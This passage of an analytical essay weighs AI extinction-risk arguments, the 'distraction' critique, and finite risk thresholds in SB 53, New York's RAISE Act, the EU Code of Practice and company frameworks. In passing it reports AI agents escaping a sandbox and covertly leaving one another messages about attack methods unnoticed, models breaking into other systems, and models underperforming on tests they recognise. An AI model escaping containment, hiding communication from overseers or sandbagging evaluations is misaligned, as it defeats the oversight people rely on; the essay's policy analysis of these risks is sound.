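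A similar infinity appears in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), which models losses as zero, or at least bounded, until an AI system crosses a critical threshold and jumps to a new state. The loss then depends on the size of the jump, or on its square, so it can grow without bound if the jump does. The model usefully describes a danger that gives little warning, but its unbounded losses come from the chosen formula, just as the growth equations in the debate about an intelligence explosion assume unbounded capability. If the formula capped losses at everything people have, the same jump would cause a finite loss.

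### How much risk infinite wealth would justify

Infinite benefits can distort a decision as much as infinite harms. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Charles Jones, the economist behind the weak-links model, calculates how much extinction risk a society should accept in exchange for the wealth AI might bring. The answer depends mainly on whether there is a limit to how good wealth can make life.

He starts from what Americans pay to avoid small risks of death. Their choices imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. If present consumption is 1 and being dead is worth 0, life now is worth 6. Two formulas that fit this starting point give very different results as people get richer.

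| Consumption, c | Value of life if u(c) = 7 − 1/c | Value of life if u(c) = 6 + ln c |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 6.5 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 8.3 |
| 100 | 6.99 | 10.6 |
| Infinite | 7 | Infinite |

With the first formula, infinite wealth is worth only 7, because people who are already very rich gain little from having more. Suppose AI has a probability p of killing everyone and otherwise brings infinite wealth. The gamble is worth (1 − p) × 7, which is more than 6 only if p is below 1 in 7, or about 14%. A tenfold rise in consumption would justify a risk of 13%, so an infinite rise justifies only about one more percentage point of risk.

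The second formula is logarithmic and has no ceiling, so infinite wealth is infinitely good. If p is the chance of extinction, the expected benefit, (1 − p) × ∞, is infinite for every p below 1. A society with these preferences should accept a 99.9% chance of extinction for a 0.1% chance of infinite wealth. This reasoning has the same form as Pascal's wager, with infinite wealth in place of heaven, and Jones finds the conclusion unappealing.

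The gap between the formulas is large even without infinite wealth. In Jones's simplest model, each year that people use AI raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% risk of extinction. With logarithmic utility, they should use it for 40 years, until they are 55 times richer, at a total risk of about one in three. With the bounded formula, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer, at a total risk of 4%. If the annual risk is 2%, they should not start under either formula. Jones says he made up both annual risk figures for illustration, so the results show how sensitive the decision is to the risk, not how long anyone should run a real system.

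A second model includes the growth that would happen without AI. A society that would grow at 2% a year anyway has less to gain from a gamble, so the highest risk it should accept for infinite wealth falls from 14% to 7.1%. The table gives this limit for several cases, where γ measures how quickly extra wealth loses its value. Utility follows the formula 7 − 1/c when γ = 2 and is almost logarithmic when γ = 1.01.

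| γ | 10% growth | Infinite wealth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite wealth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

The last two columns assume that AI also cuts the ordinary death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which would double life expectancy to 200 years. When γ is 2 or 3, this longer life matters far more than infinite wealth. The ceiling on the value of extra consumption doesn't apply to it, because it adds whole years, which are also what extinction takes away. A society that cared only about income would turn down a 25% risk of extinction, but one that expected AI to cure most diseases might accept it.

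Caring more about future generations can raise or lower the acceptable risk. If AI brings infinite wealth but no medical progress, putting much more weight on the future lowers the acceptable risk at γ = 2 from 7.1% to 3.1%, because more is at stake. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises it from 30.4% to 91.2%, because later generations would live longer too. The 91.2% figure is a reason to be cautious about using the model for policy. In the model, a 10% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, and Jones acknowledges that many people would disagree. The model also leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer.

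It is hard to test whether the value of wealth has a ceiling. The two formulas give similar results at today's incomes, where economists have data, but diverge at incomes nobody has ever had. Jones favours the bounded version partly because it is already a standard assumption in much of economics and partly because the alternative leads to absurd gambles. The second reason resembles Aumann's argument for bounded utility, and Ord would object that wanting to avoid absurd infinities doesn't show that the ceiling exists. The data suggest that people value safety more as they get richer. This fits both formulas, but it fits a steep fall in the value of extra wealth better than a world where money is all that matters.

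### Acting without an infinity

Finite stakes are enough to justify spending on AI safety. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models several outcomes of an AI takeover and finds that reducing the risk is worth paying for even when the risk is low. The exception is when utility is unbounded, because the chance of limitless wealth can then outweigh the loss of everyone's future. Infinite benefits would therefore weaken the case for caution.

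Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value of about $10 million that Americans put on their own lives. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 per person, more than annual U.S. output per person. If that risk is spread over two decades, spending 5% of GDP a year to prevent it could be justified, depending on how much the spending reduces the risk. In most of the cases he considers, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile, even if future generations' welfare counts for nothing.

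Shulman and Thornley reach a similar view about catastrophes in general, including nuclear wars and pandemics. They say standard cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing them. In their view, democracies should not use arguments from the vast number of future lives, because these would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today to reduce the risk. Preventing an infinite loss would justify any expense, and voters asked to pay could reasonably want to know how much safety their money would buy.

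## Does talk of unlimited risk hide limited harms?

Voters can't judge how much safety their money buys without a description of the danger, and calling the risk "unlimited" doesn't describe it. Some critics think such language is also harmful. They say it draws attention away from the harm AI already does, is too vague to test or act on, flatters AI companies by exaggerating what they sell, and justifies handing power to a few experts or firms. Each complaint needs its own evidence, because a warning can be vague without distracting anyone, and it can be correct even if the person giving it profits.

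### Harms with names and numbers

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI, as Florida had done in June. According to Tech Policy Press's "Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI" (October 2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The complaints say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and either assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI, which also faces more than a dozen private suits, says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections". A court may reject the allegations, but they concern a particular product and particular injuries, so both sides can examine the evidence and the court can rule on it.

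Researchers have measured other harms precisely. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, lists discrimination among the social risks of AI and cites a 2019 study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues of a program that helped American hospitals choose patients for extra care by predicting how much each would cost. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white ones, the program underestimated how ill Black patients were. Obermeyer's team calculated that correcting this would raise the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%, and suggested predicting illness instead of cost.

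O'Sullivan gives a third example in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in Noema magazine. He writes that Elon Musk's AI company puts 1,200 to 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and other pollutants into the air of Boxtown, a working-class and largely Black community in Memphis. Environmental lawyers had estimated that range from what the site's gas turbines could emit in a year, so measurements at the site could confirm or correct it.

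### Competition for attention

O'Sullivan thinks talk of superintelligence hides the harm that algorithms do now. He mentions warehouse workers whose handheld devices time their every movement, and content moderators, mostly in poorer countries, who suffer trauma from viewing violence and abuse so that AI can learn to filter it. In his view, any time spent debating how to align a machine that doesn't exist is taken from the people already being hurt.

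The complaint became common in 2023. A *Nature* editorial that June was headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", and *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) quotes its view that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender also argued that year, in *Scientific American*, that speculation about future systems diverts attention from demonstrated harms and suits the technology companies.

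In *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, Agar and Vilaça (2025) explain how worry about superintelligence might divert attention from other threats. People care more about saving Siberian tigers than sandy blind mole-rats, although both are endangered, because tigers have charisma. Skynet, the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films, has charisma too, and climate change does not. Agar and Vilaça add the psychologist Elke Weber's idea that people have a "finite pool of worry", so more worry about one threat leaves less for the others. They suspect that some of the worry about superintelligence has grown because of good films rather than new evidence.

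They grant that superintelligence is possible but don't estimate how much worry it deserves, so they can't show that people worry about it too much. Their argument also depends on the pool being fixed, which researchers can test.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, balanced for gender and political ideology. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Three groups read five headlines with short opening texts, about either catastrophic risks from AI, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in style.

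Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how much it would matter if it happened. If catastrophe headlines distract people, those who read them should have rated immediate harms lower than the control group did. The table shows the effect of the catastrophe headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four would pass a 5% test by luck, so the last column adjusts for the number of tests. Values below 0.05 in that column usually count as a real effect.

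| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
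| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in February they increased it. The only result that supports the critics is a fall in concern of 0.42 points in May, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The fall did not reappear in the June experiment, which was larger and asked everyone to rate every outcome instead of one chosen at random. The unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies that the June result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of 0.4. The headlines may therefore distract people slightly from immediate harms, but a large effect is unlikely. People in every group thought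 AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than a catastrophe.

The experiments tested the effect of one short reading, while the critics worry about years of repetition. People using a rating scale can also report more worry about every risk, whereas a parliamentary committee has limited time and has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the question as still open for funding, expertise and regulation. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in taking the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes's own summary for the University of Zurich makes the more careful claim that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems.

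### Budgets, laws and news

Evidence about institutions is thinner, and most of it dates from 2023 and 2024. The available grant figures show little sign that extinction warnings drew money away from work on AI's present harms. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, a few months after extinction warnings filled the news, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years. That November ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work focused on present harms. Funders might still have given more if nobody had mentioned extinction.

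The record on lawmaking is mixed. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) point to California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content in 2024 but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. They add that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and job losses. O'Sullivan reads the order differently, because its toughest duties fell on developers of very large models, most of which did not yet exist. He also notes that Britain built a government institute around extreme risks. At Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four round tables on risk dealt with extreme dangers, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness.

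Extreme risks can therefore dominate a meeting's agenda while legislators continue to pass laws about ordinary ones. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction claim is largely unsupported, though they accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, cleaning bias out of training data may do nothing to keep a superintelligence under control. (One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme AI risks.)

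Hoes and Gilardi cite a study of British headlines which found that alarmist stories often had existential themes. The study doesn't show which stories editors dropped to make room for them. The eight attorneys general sued OpenAI only a month after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had put extinction back in the headlines, so the coverage hadn't distracted them, although such suits take months to prepare.

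### Claims too vague to test

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) make the most systematic case that the warnings are vague. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk, selected from 233 search results. Many defined AGI poorly or tied the danger to AI becoming conscious, without explaining how that would happen. Few were clear about which warning signs to watch for. Some still attached exact numbers to events nobody has seen. One proposed that AI agents built on language models could reduce the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AGI to about 0.05%. Bareis and colleagues think such figures make speculation look objective. They also found almost no discussion of the chips, money and politics that any such future would depend on.

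Their sample probably makes the field look vaguer than it is. They searched two databases of academic journals in September 2024, and they acknowledge that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate. AI companies and independent evaluators publish much of their technical work outside journals, so the search would have missed it. Both people who warn of disaster and people who doubt it use vague terms. Swoboda and colleagues note that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who fears a catastrophe, uses "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere and thinks the fear is misplaced, uses "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks" in much the same way.

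The complaint is right about literally unlimited power, because no finite record could confirm or refute it. Narrower claims are easier to check. Anyone with access to a sandbox can test whether an AI stays inside it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of theirs. Common Dreams' *The AI Emergency Is Already Here* reports that they also left more than 100,000 messages for one another about vulnerabilities and attack methods, and that nobody noticed them moving through the company's research systems. A company can measure how long its staff take to detect an escape and try to shorten that time. This wouldn't establish how likely extinction is, but it would make part of a vague fear measurable.

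Some people who fear catastrophe share this complaint. Amodei recalls that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible people discussing AI risk became the most prominent. They used language that resembled religion or science fiction and called for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He thinks this made a backlash inevitable, and that by 2025 the promise of AI was driving many political decisions even as the real danger came closer. He would support much stronger government action if there were better evidence of imminent, concrete danger and enough detail about it to write rules that might work. A rule against "unlimited risk" would lack that detail, so no company could tell whether it was complying.

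Vague warnings may not even win public support. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who tested messages on 1,063 people, argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigns about extinction have not produced sustained public pressure, and that concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, warnings about extinction draw less public attention away from ordinary harms than the distraction claim assumes, and people who want action on extreme risks have their own reasons to talk about ordinary ones.

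### Fear as advertising

O'Sullivan thinks warnings about superintelligence are good for business. A company that says it is building humanity's last invention can ask investors to overlook ordinary measures such as profit, and he believes this helps explain why Microsoft put $13 billion into OpenAI. Common Dreams' *An AI Smarter Than the Humans Running Things Now?* applies this idea to the summer of 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. It says that "a rogue agent doubles as a press release" at a time when AI companies are seeking money from the stock market.

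Investment rose as the warnings spread. Swoboda and colleagues report that funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion in 2023. They think ChatGPT caused both the investment and the fear. That explanation is simpler, since investors could try the product themselves, but the warnings may also have contributed.

They add that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products. OpenAI has sometimes acted similarly. In 2024 whistleblowers complained to the US financial regulator that the company used restrictive agreements to stop employees from reporting safety risks. A company that expected to profit from every kind of fear would have little reason to do that, although it might still want to choose which fears reach the public.

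Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026) describes a stronger test of motives. On 12 September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to slow down and said Anthropic would give independent auditors permanent access to its systems, equal to that of its own employees. Altman agreed within an hour, and Musk wrote "Dario is right". President Trump dismissed the idea of a slowdown the next day, and Vice President JD Vance called the companies' pleas for regulation a Trojan horse. A company risks little by asking everyone to slow down if it expects the government to refuse. Admitting auditors is riskier, because they might find something that frightens customers or investors, so it is better evidence of sincerity if the company goes through with it. Executives' motives also can't explain every warning, since Geoffrey Hinton left Google largely so that he could criticise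 the technology giants freely.

Events have weakened the critics' charge that the companies exaggerate, which is separate from whether they profit. O'Sullivan wrote in 2025 that researchers had been promising human-level AI within a couple of decades since the middle of the 20th century. He was right about the history, but within a year AI had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, and METR had found that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The products are now closer to what the companies claim, though a claim of literally unlimited power would still be an exaggeration and, as Narayanan and Kapoor stress, a capable model takes time to change an economy.

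### Who gets to decide

The complaint about power is that fear of AI makes democracy look too slow. O'Sullivan writes that executives present themselves as humanity's reluctant guardians, the only people responsible enough to build something so dangerous, which makes public debate seem a luxury. New Humanist's *He who fights monsters... and AI* warns that frightened democracies may reach for emergency powers. It also notes that AI leaders trust one another selectively. In 2016 Musk accused Google DeepMind of a philosophy that could lead to an AI dictatorship, but now says his own company can be trusted with superintelligence. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, adds that people who believe humanity's fate depends on winning a race tend to care less about the damage they do along the way.

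The experts who study extinction face the same charge. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) object that their field's dominant approach defines existential risk as the loss of an enormous amount of future value, which relies on ethical views most people don't hold. They consider the approach undemocratic because it matches the interests of elites who are adding to the danger.

Someone can make this complaint without thinking the danger is imaginary. Tangermann, in *Historian Warns That AI Is Likely to Cause Human Extinction*, reports that the historian and philosopher Émile Torres has argued that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, also accuses AI companies of deploying extremely dangerous technology without the people's consent. On this view, the danger is a reason to take decisions away from the companies.

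Fear of extinction can therefore support opposite policies. The California bill that Newsom vetoed would have created an oversight board, required safety tests and made large AI companies legally liable for harm. After further warnings in November 2026, Representative Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, as Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports. The claim that AI may kill everyone supports putting a particular company in charge only if somebody will build such AI anyway and that company would be the safest builder. Critics can reject either premise without disputing the danger.

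Power can also become concentrated for reasons other than fear. The Trump administration justifies its AI policy by citing the race with China and has compared the task to the Manhattan Project, while the president says the only control AI needs is a strong, smart president. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and he soon returned. O'Sullivan takes this as proof that AI companies abandon talk of saving humanity when it threatens profits. If so, Microsoft's money and the staff's loyalty mattered more than fear of superintelligence.

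The complaint is strongest when people take "infinite" literally, because preventing an infinite loss would justify any expense and the loss of any freedom. If the danger is finite, the government has to show how much safety a measure would bring and why a milder one wouldn't be enough.

### When small harms add up

*Big Bang, Low Bar* asks why people shouldn't care about both present and future risks, and about the connections between them. Some remedies would help with both. The Progressive's *We Must Rise To Meet the AI Threat* (2026) calls for a halt to new data centres for training the largest models until there are enforceable standards for safety, environmental protection and transparency. A halt could limit pollution in places like Boxtown and slow the race to superintelligence. O'Sullivan's proposals include requiring developers to demonstrate safety before deployment and setting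 international limits on the most dangerous research, which many people who fear extinction also want.

The overlap is only partial. Halting data centres would not have corrected the hospital program, which needed a better choice of what to predict. Similarly, Swoboda and colleagues argue that tackling ordinary human failings such as carelessness and greed would reduce many serious risks from AI, but that this doesn't mean nobody needs to study how a superintelligence might take control.

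Kasirzadeh connects present and future harms more closely. Toby Ord has described an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event. Kasirzadeh proposes a second route to catastrophe, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until an event it could once have survived causes an unrecoverable collapse. Suppose a society can survive any shock smaller than 10, and every lasting harm lowers that limit by 1. A shock of 4 is survivable at first, but after seven lasting harms the limit is 3, so the same shock is fatal.

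To illustrate this, she imagines the world in 2040. Fake content has made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals take over household devices and use them to attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Mass surveillance has worn away trust in government, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to solve. For example, a government that people don't trust will struggle to manage an epidemic. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) similarly argues that the harm existing AI does to politics and society could make other existential risks worse.

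If this is right, adding up present harms one at a time underestimates them, and reducing them also helps prevent catastrophe. But Kasirzadeh's scenario is a thought experiment, and she doesn't try to locate the critical thresholds. Societies also repair themselves, so the scenario requires harms to accumulate faster than people can undo them, and the final collapse to be permanent. Without evidence on those points, almost any harm could count as a step towards extinction, and critics could call the theory as vague as the warnings it was meant to improve on.

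### What a count of known harms leaves out

Counting only measured harms leads to the opposite error of understating severe risks that have rarely or never occurred. Nuclear war has killed nobody since 1945, so a ranking by deaths since then would place it below lightning. Courts are similarly limited because they mostly deal with injuries that have already happened, and nobody would survive extinction to bring a case.

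Economists have reasons to expect people to neglect even well-known dangers. A speech published by the Australian Treasury (2026) examines why markets and governments are likely to spend too little on preventing extinction. Safety benefits every country, including those that contribute nothing, so each has a reason to let others pay for it. Many of the people who would benefit haven't been born yet, so they can't vote or pay. A company that makes its AI safer bears the full cost but receives only a tiny share of the benefit.

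Agar and Vilaça's remedy for charismatic threats, which they call imagination insurance, is to think up as many causes of extinction as possible before deciding how much each one matters. This also counts against relying on measured harms alone, because nobody could have records of most of the causes on such a list. Each cause would still need some estimate of how likely it is and how much a precaution would reduce the risk. That estimate might be very rough, but other people could dispute its assumptions and compare it with the cost of cleaner air in Memphis or a safer chatbot.

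## Finite risk thresholds in laws, company policies and insurance

Legislators, companies and insurers have to act before anyone can estimate these risks well. They usually choose a finite level of harm or capability and attach duties to it.

The State of California did this in September 2025 with SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models. The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

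1. It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. It acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
3. It evades the control of its developer or user.

Falls in share prices don't count as damage. Without that exception, one bad day on the stock market could pass the billion-dollar mark.

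New York later adopted the same definition. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) says the state originally defined "critical harm" using thresholds of 100 deaths or $1 billion. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says an amendment replaced that term and those figures with California's. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

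A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft shows that California's own figure also started at 100 people, before it changed to more than 50. The new number came out of negotiation, as speed limits do, not from a finding that harm becomes catastrophic at the 51st casualty. It can still be useful because everyone knows what it is.

Neither California nor New York bans a model that poses a catastrophic risk. The definition of that risk determines what the largest developers, with more than $500 million in annual revenue, have to assess and disclose. They must publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The New York State Senate's *Responsible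 AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any of these developers, so the laws probably rely more on publicity than on fines.

### The European Union's definition without a number

The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk without a numerical threshold. The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, have a significant impact on the European market, and be able to spread widely. The impact may come from a model's reach or from its effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

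The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives companies a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure these models. Companies that sign must examine at least four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For each, a company sets its own measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached. It then adds a safety margin and may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable.

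A company can express its risk estimate as a range of percentages and euros, or as "moderate" or "critical". Two companies could therefore both follow the Code while accepting very different risks, though each must justify its decision to the EU's AI Office.

The Code's reporting rules are more definite. A company has two days to report that its model led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten days for a death. It must report even a single death that the model caused only indirectly. California also requires companies to report a single death, but mainly when it results from a loss of control or from someone stealing or altering a model.

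Lawmakers use a second kind of threshold, the amount of computing used in training, to decide which models to cover. California and New York cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, while the EU presumes that models above 10²⁵ pose systemic risk. Developers can work out a model's total before training starts, but the thresholds go out of date. The experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* say in an accompanying statement that they wrote it for about 5 to 15 companies. They warn that hundreds of models could pass the EU's threshold within a few years.

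### How a capability threshold works

OpenAI and Anthropic have used much higher figures for harm than California does. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, gave similar examples of catastrophe.

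| Text | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | The same | The same |
| EU definition of systemic risk | No number | No number |
| OpenAI's framework (April 2025) | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Anthropic's policy (September 2023) | Thousands killed | Hundreds of billions of dollars |

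A company can't measure such harm before it happens, so it watches for abilities that could lead to it. A capability threshold has three parts, which OpenAI's rule on biological and chemical weapons illustrates:

1. A stated ability. A model reaches the "High" level if it could give someone with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat.
2. A test for it. Evaluators can set the model relevant problems, ask specialists to judge its answers, or compare how well people do with and without its help.
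3. The safeguards it triggers. At "High", OpenAI must have sufficient protections in place before release, such as monitoring, blocked answers and security against theft. At "Critical", where the model could help an expert develop a dangerous new threat, protections must also be in place during development.

The test is usually the weakest part of a threshold policy. A model that fails today may succeed next month with better instructions or tools, and it may perform worse on purpose if it recognises the test. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had passed a similar weapons threshold, so it applied the stricter safeguards. That is a sensible way to handle a doubtful result, but it burdens the company each time, which gives it a reason to redefine the threshold.

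Some thresholds concern the speed of AI research. In 2025, Anthropic's policy set one at two years' worth of growth in effective computing power within a single year, based on the average pace from 2018 to 2024. Effective computing power counts better algorithms as well as more chips, and Anthropic estimated the increase at roughly a thousandfold. The threshold applied to projected increases as well as observed ones, so the company could act before an intelligence explosion happened.

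Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, accepts that such commitments are often vague and poorly justified, and compares them to an early version of a product that a company releases to improve it. He thinks critics should pay more attention to how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the open questions in them.

Companies can also weaken their frameworks when they revise them. OpenAI's 2025 version lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Time reported that Anthropic had dropped its promise to train a model only if it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. SB 53 makes such changes more visible by requiring large developers to publish and explain any material change within 30 days. These developers can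 be fined for breaking their own frameworks, but they can lower the standards in those frameworks beforehand.

Harm on the scale in the companies' definitions may be close. Amodei warned in September 2026 that misaligned AI agents could build lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within six to twelve months, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. That would be hundreds of times California's threshold. Anthropic had already concluded that disclosure laws were not enough. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes Anthropic's proposal for compulsory outside testing and a government agency that could block or withdraw models.

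### OpenAI's proposed limit on superintelligence

On 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed industry-wide thresholds to limit how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that even a perfectly aligned AI may be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding. The thresholds could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. A company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Physics may allow far greater intelligence than people would accept, so this ceiling would exist only because companies had agreed to it.

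They suggest measuring progress mainly by perplexity, another way of expressing the pretraining loss that OpenAI had published eight days earlier. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Suppose a model gives the two tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. Its perplexity is √(2 × 8) = 4, so on average it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. The loss is the natural logarithm of the perplexity, about 1.39 here. The loss of OpenAI's models fell from 0.99 to 0.76, so their perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

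PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that developers often learn what a model can do only after building it. Perplexity can serve as an earlier warning because developers can track it during training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects new transformative abilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, although he doesn't know what they will be. He wants companies to agree on a first limit and not to pass it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

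Perplexity is hard to compare between companies, partly because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 20. If one divides it into 25 tokens and the other into 20, their average losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0. Companies could fix this by measuring loss per character, but they would also need to use the same test text. OpenAI's figures come from its own private code, so outsiders can't reproduce them.

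Perplexity also does not measure what a model gains after pretraining. thezvi observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little on OpenAI's chart, so a limit based on perplexity alone would have treated them as nearly equal. Altman and Brockman would also use other evaluations, and the limit would have to rely heavily on those.

The measure also doesn't show how a model compares with people, which is what the proposed limit is about. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people were worse at predicting the next token than even fairly small language models, which were less intelligent than people in most other ways. Someone would have to decide what loss corresponds to "too far beyond us". A company close to the limit would also have a reason to make its model look worse, for example by choosing a harder test text.

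Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen if one did not. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called it "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. Leaving these details open is a serious gap because a company that holds back can lose ground to its rivals. OpenAI says that pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it doesn't know whether its rivals follow comparable standards. Without checks, each company would have a reason to keep going while the others slowed down.

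Amodei published a rival plan a few hours earlier. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he wants a law that would let regulators block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, except for safety work. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* says the main difference is that an agreement between laboratories would decide in OpenAI's plan, while the law would decide in Amodei's. His plan better explains who would check compliance and what would happen after a breach, but he also gives no value for the first threshold.

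### Why insurers and courts need finite losses

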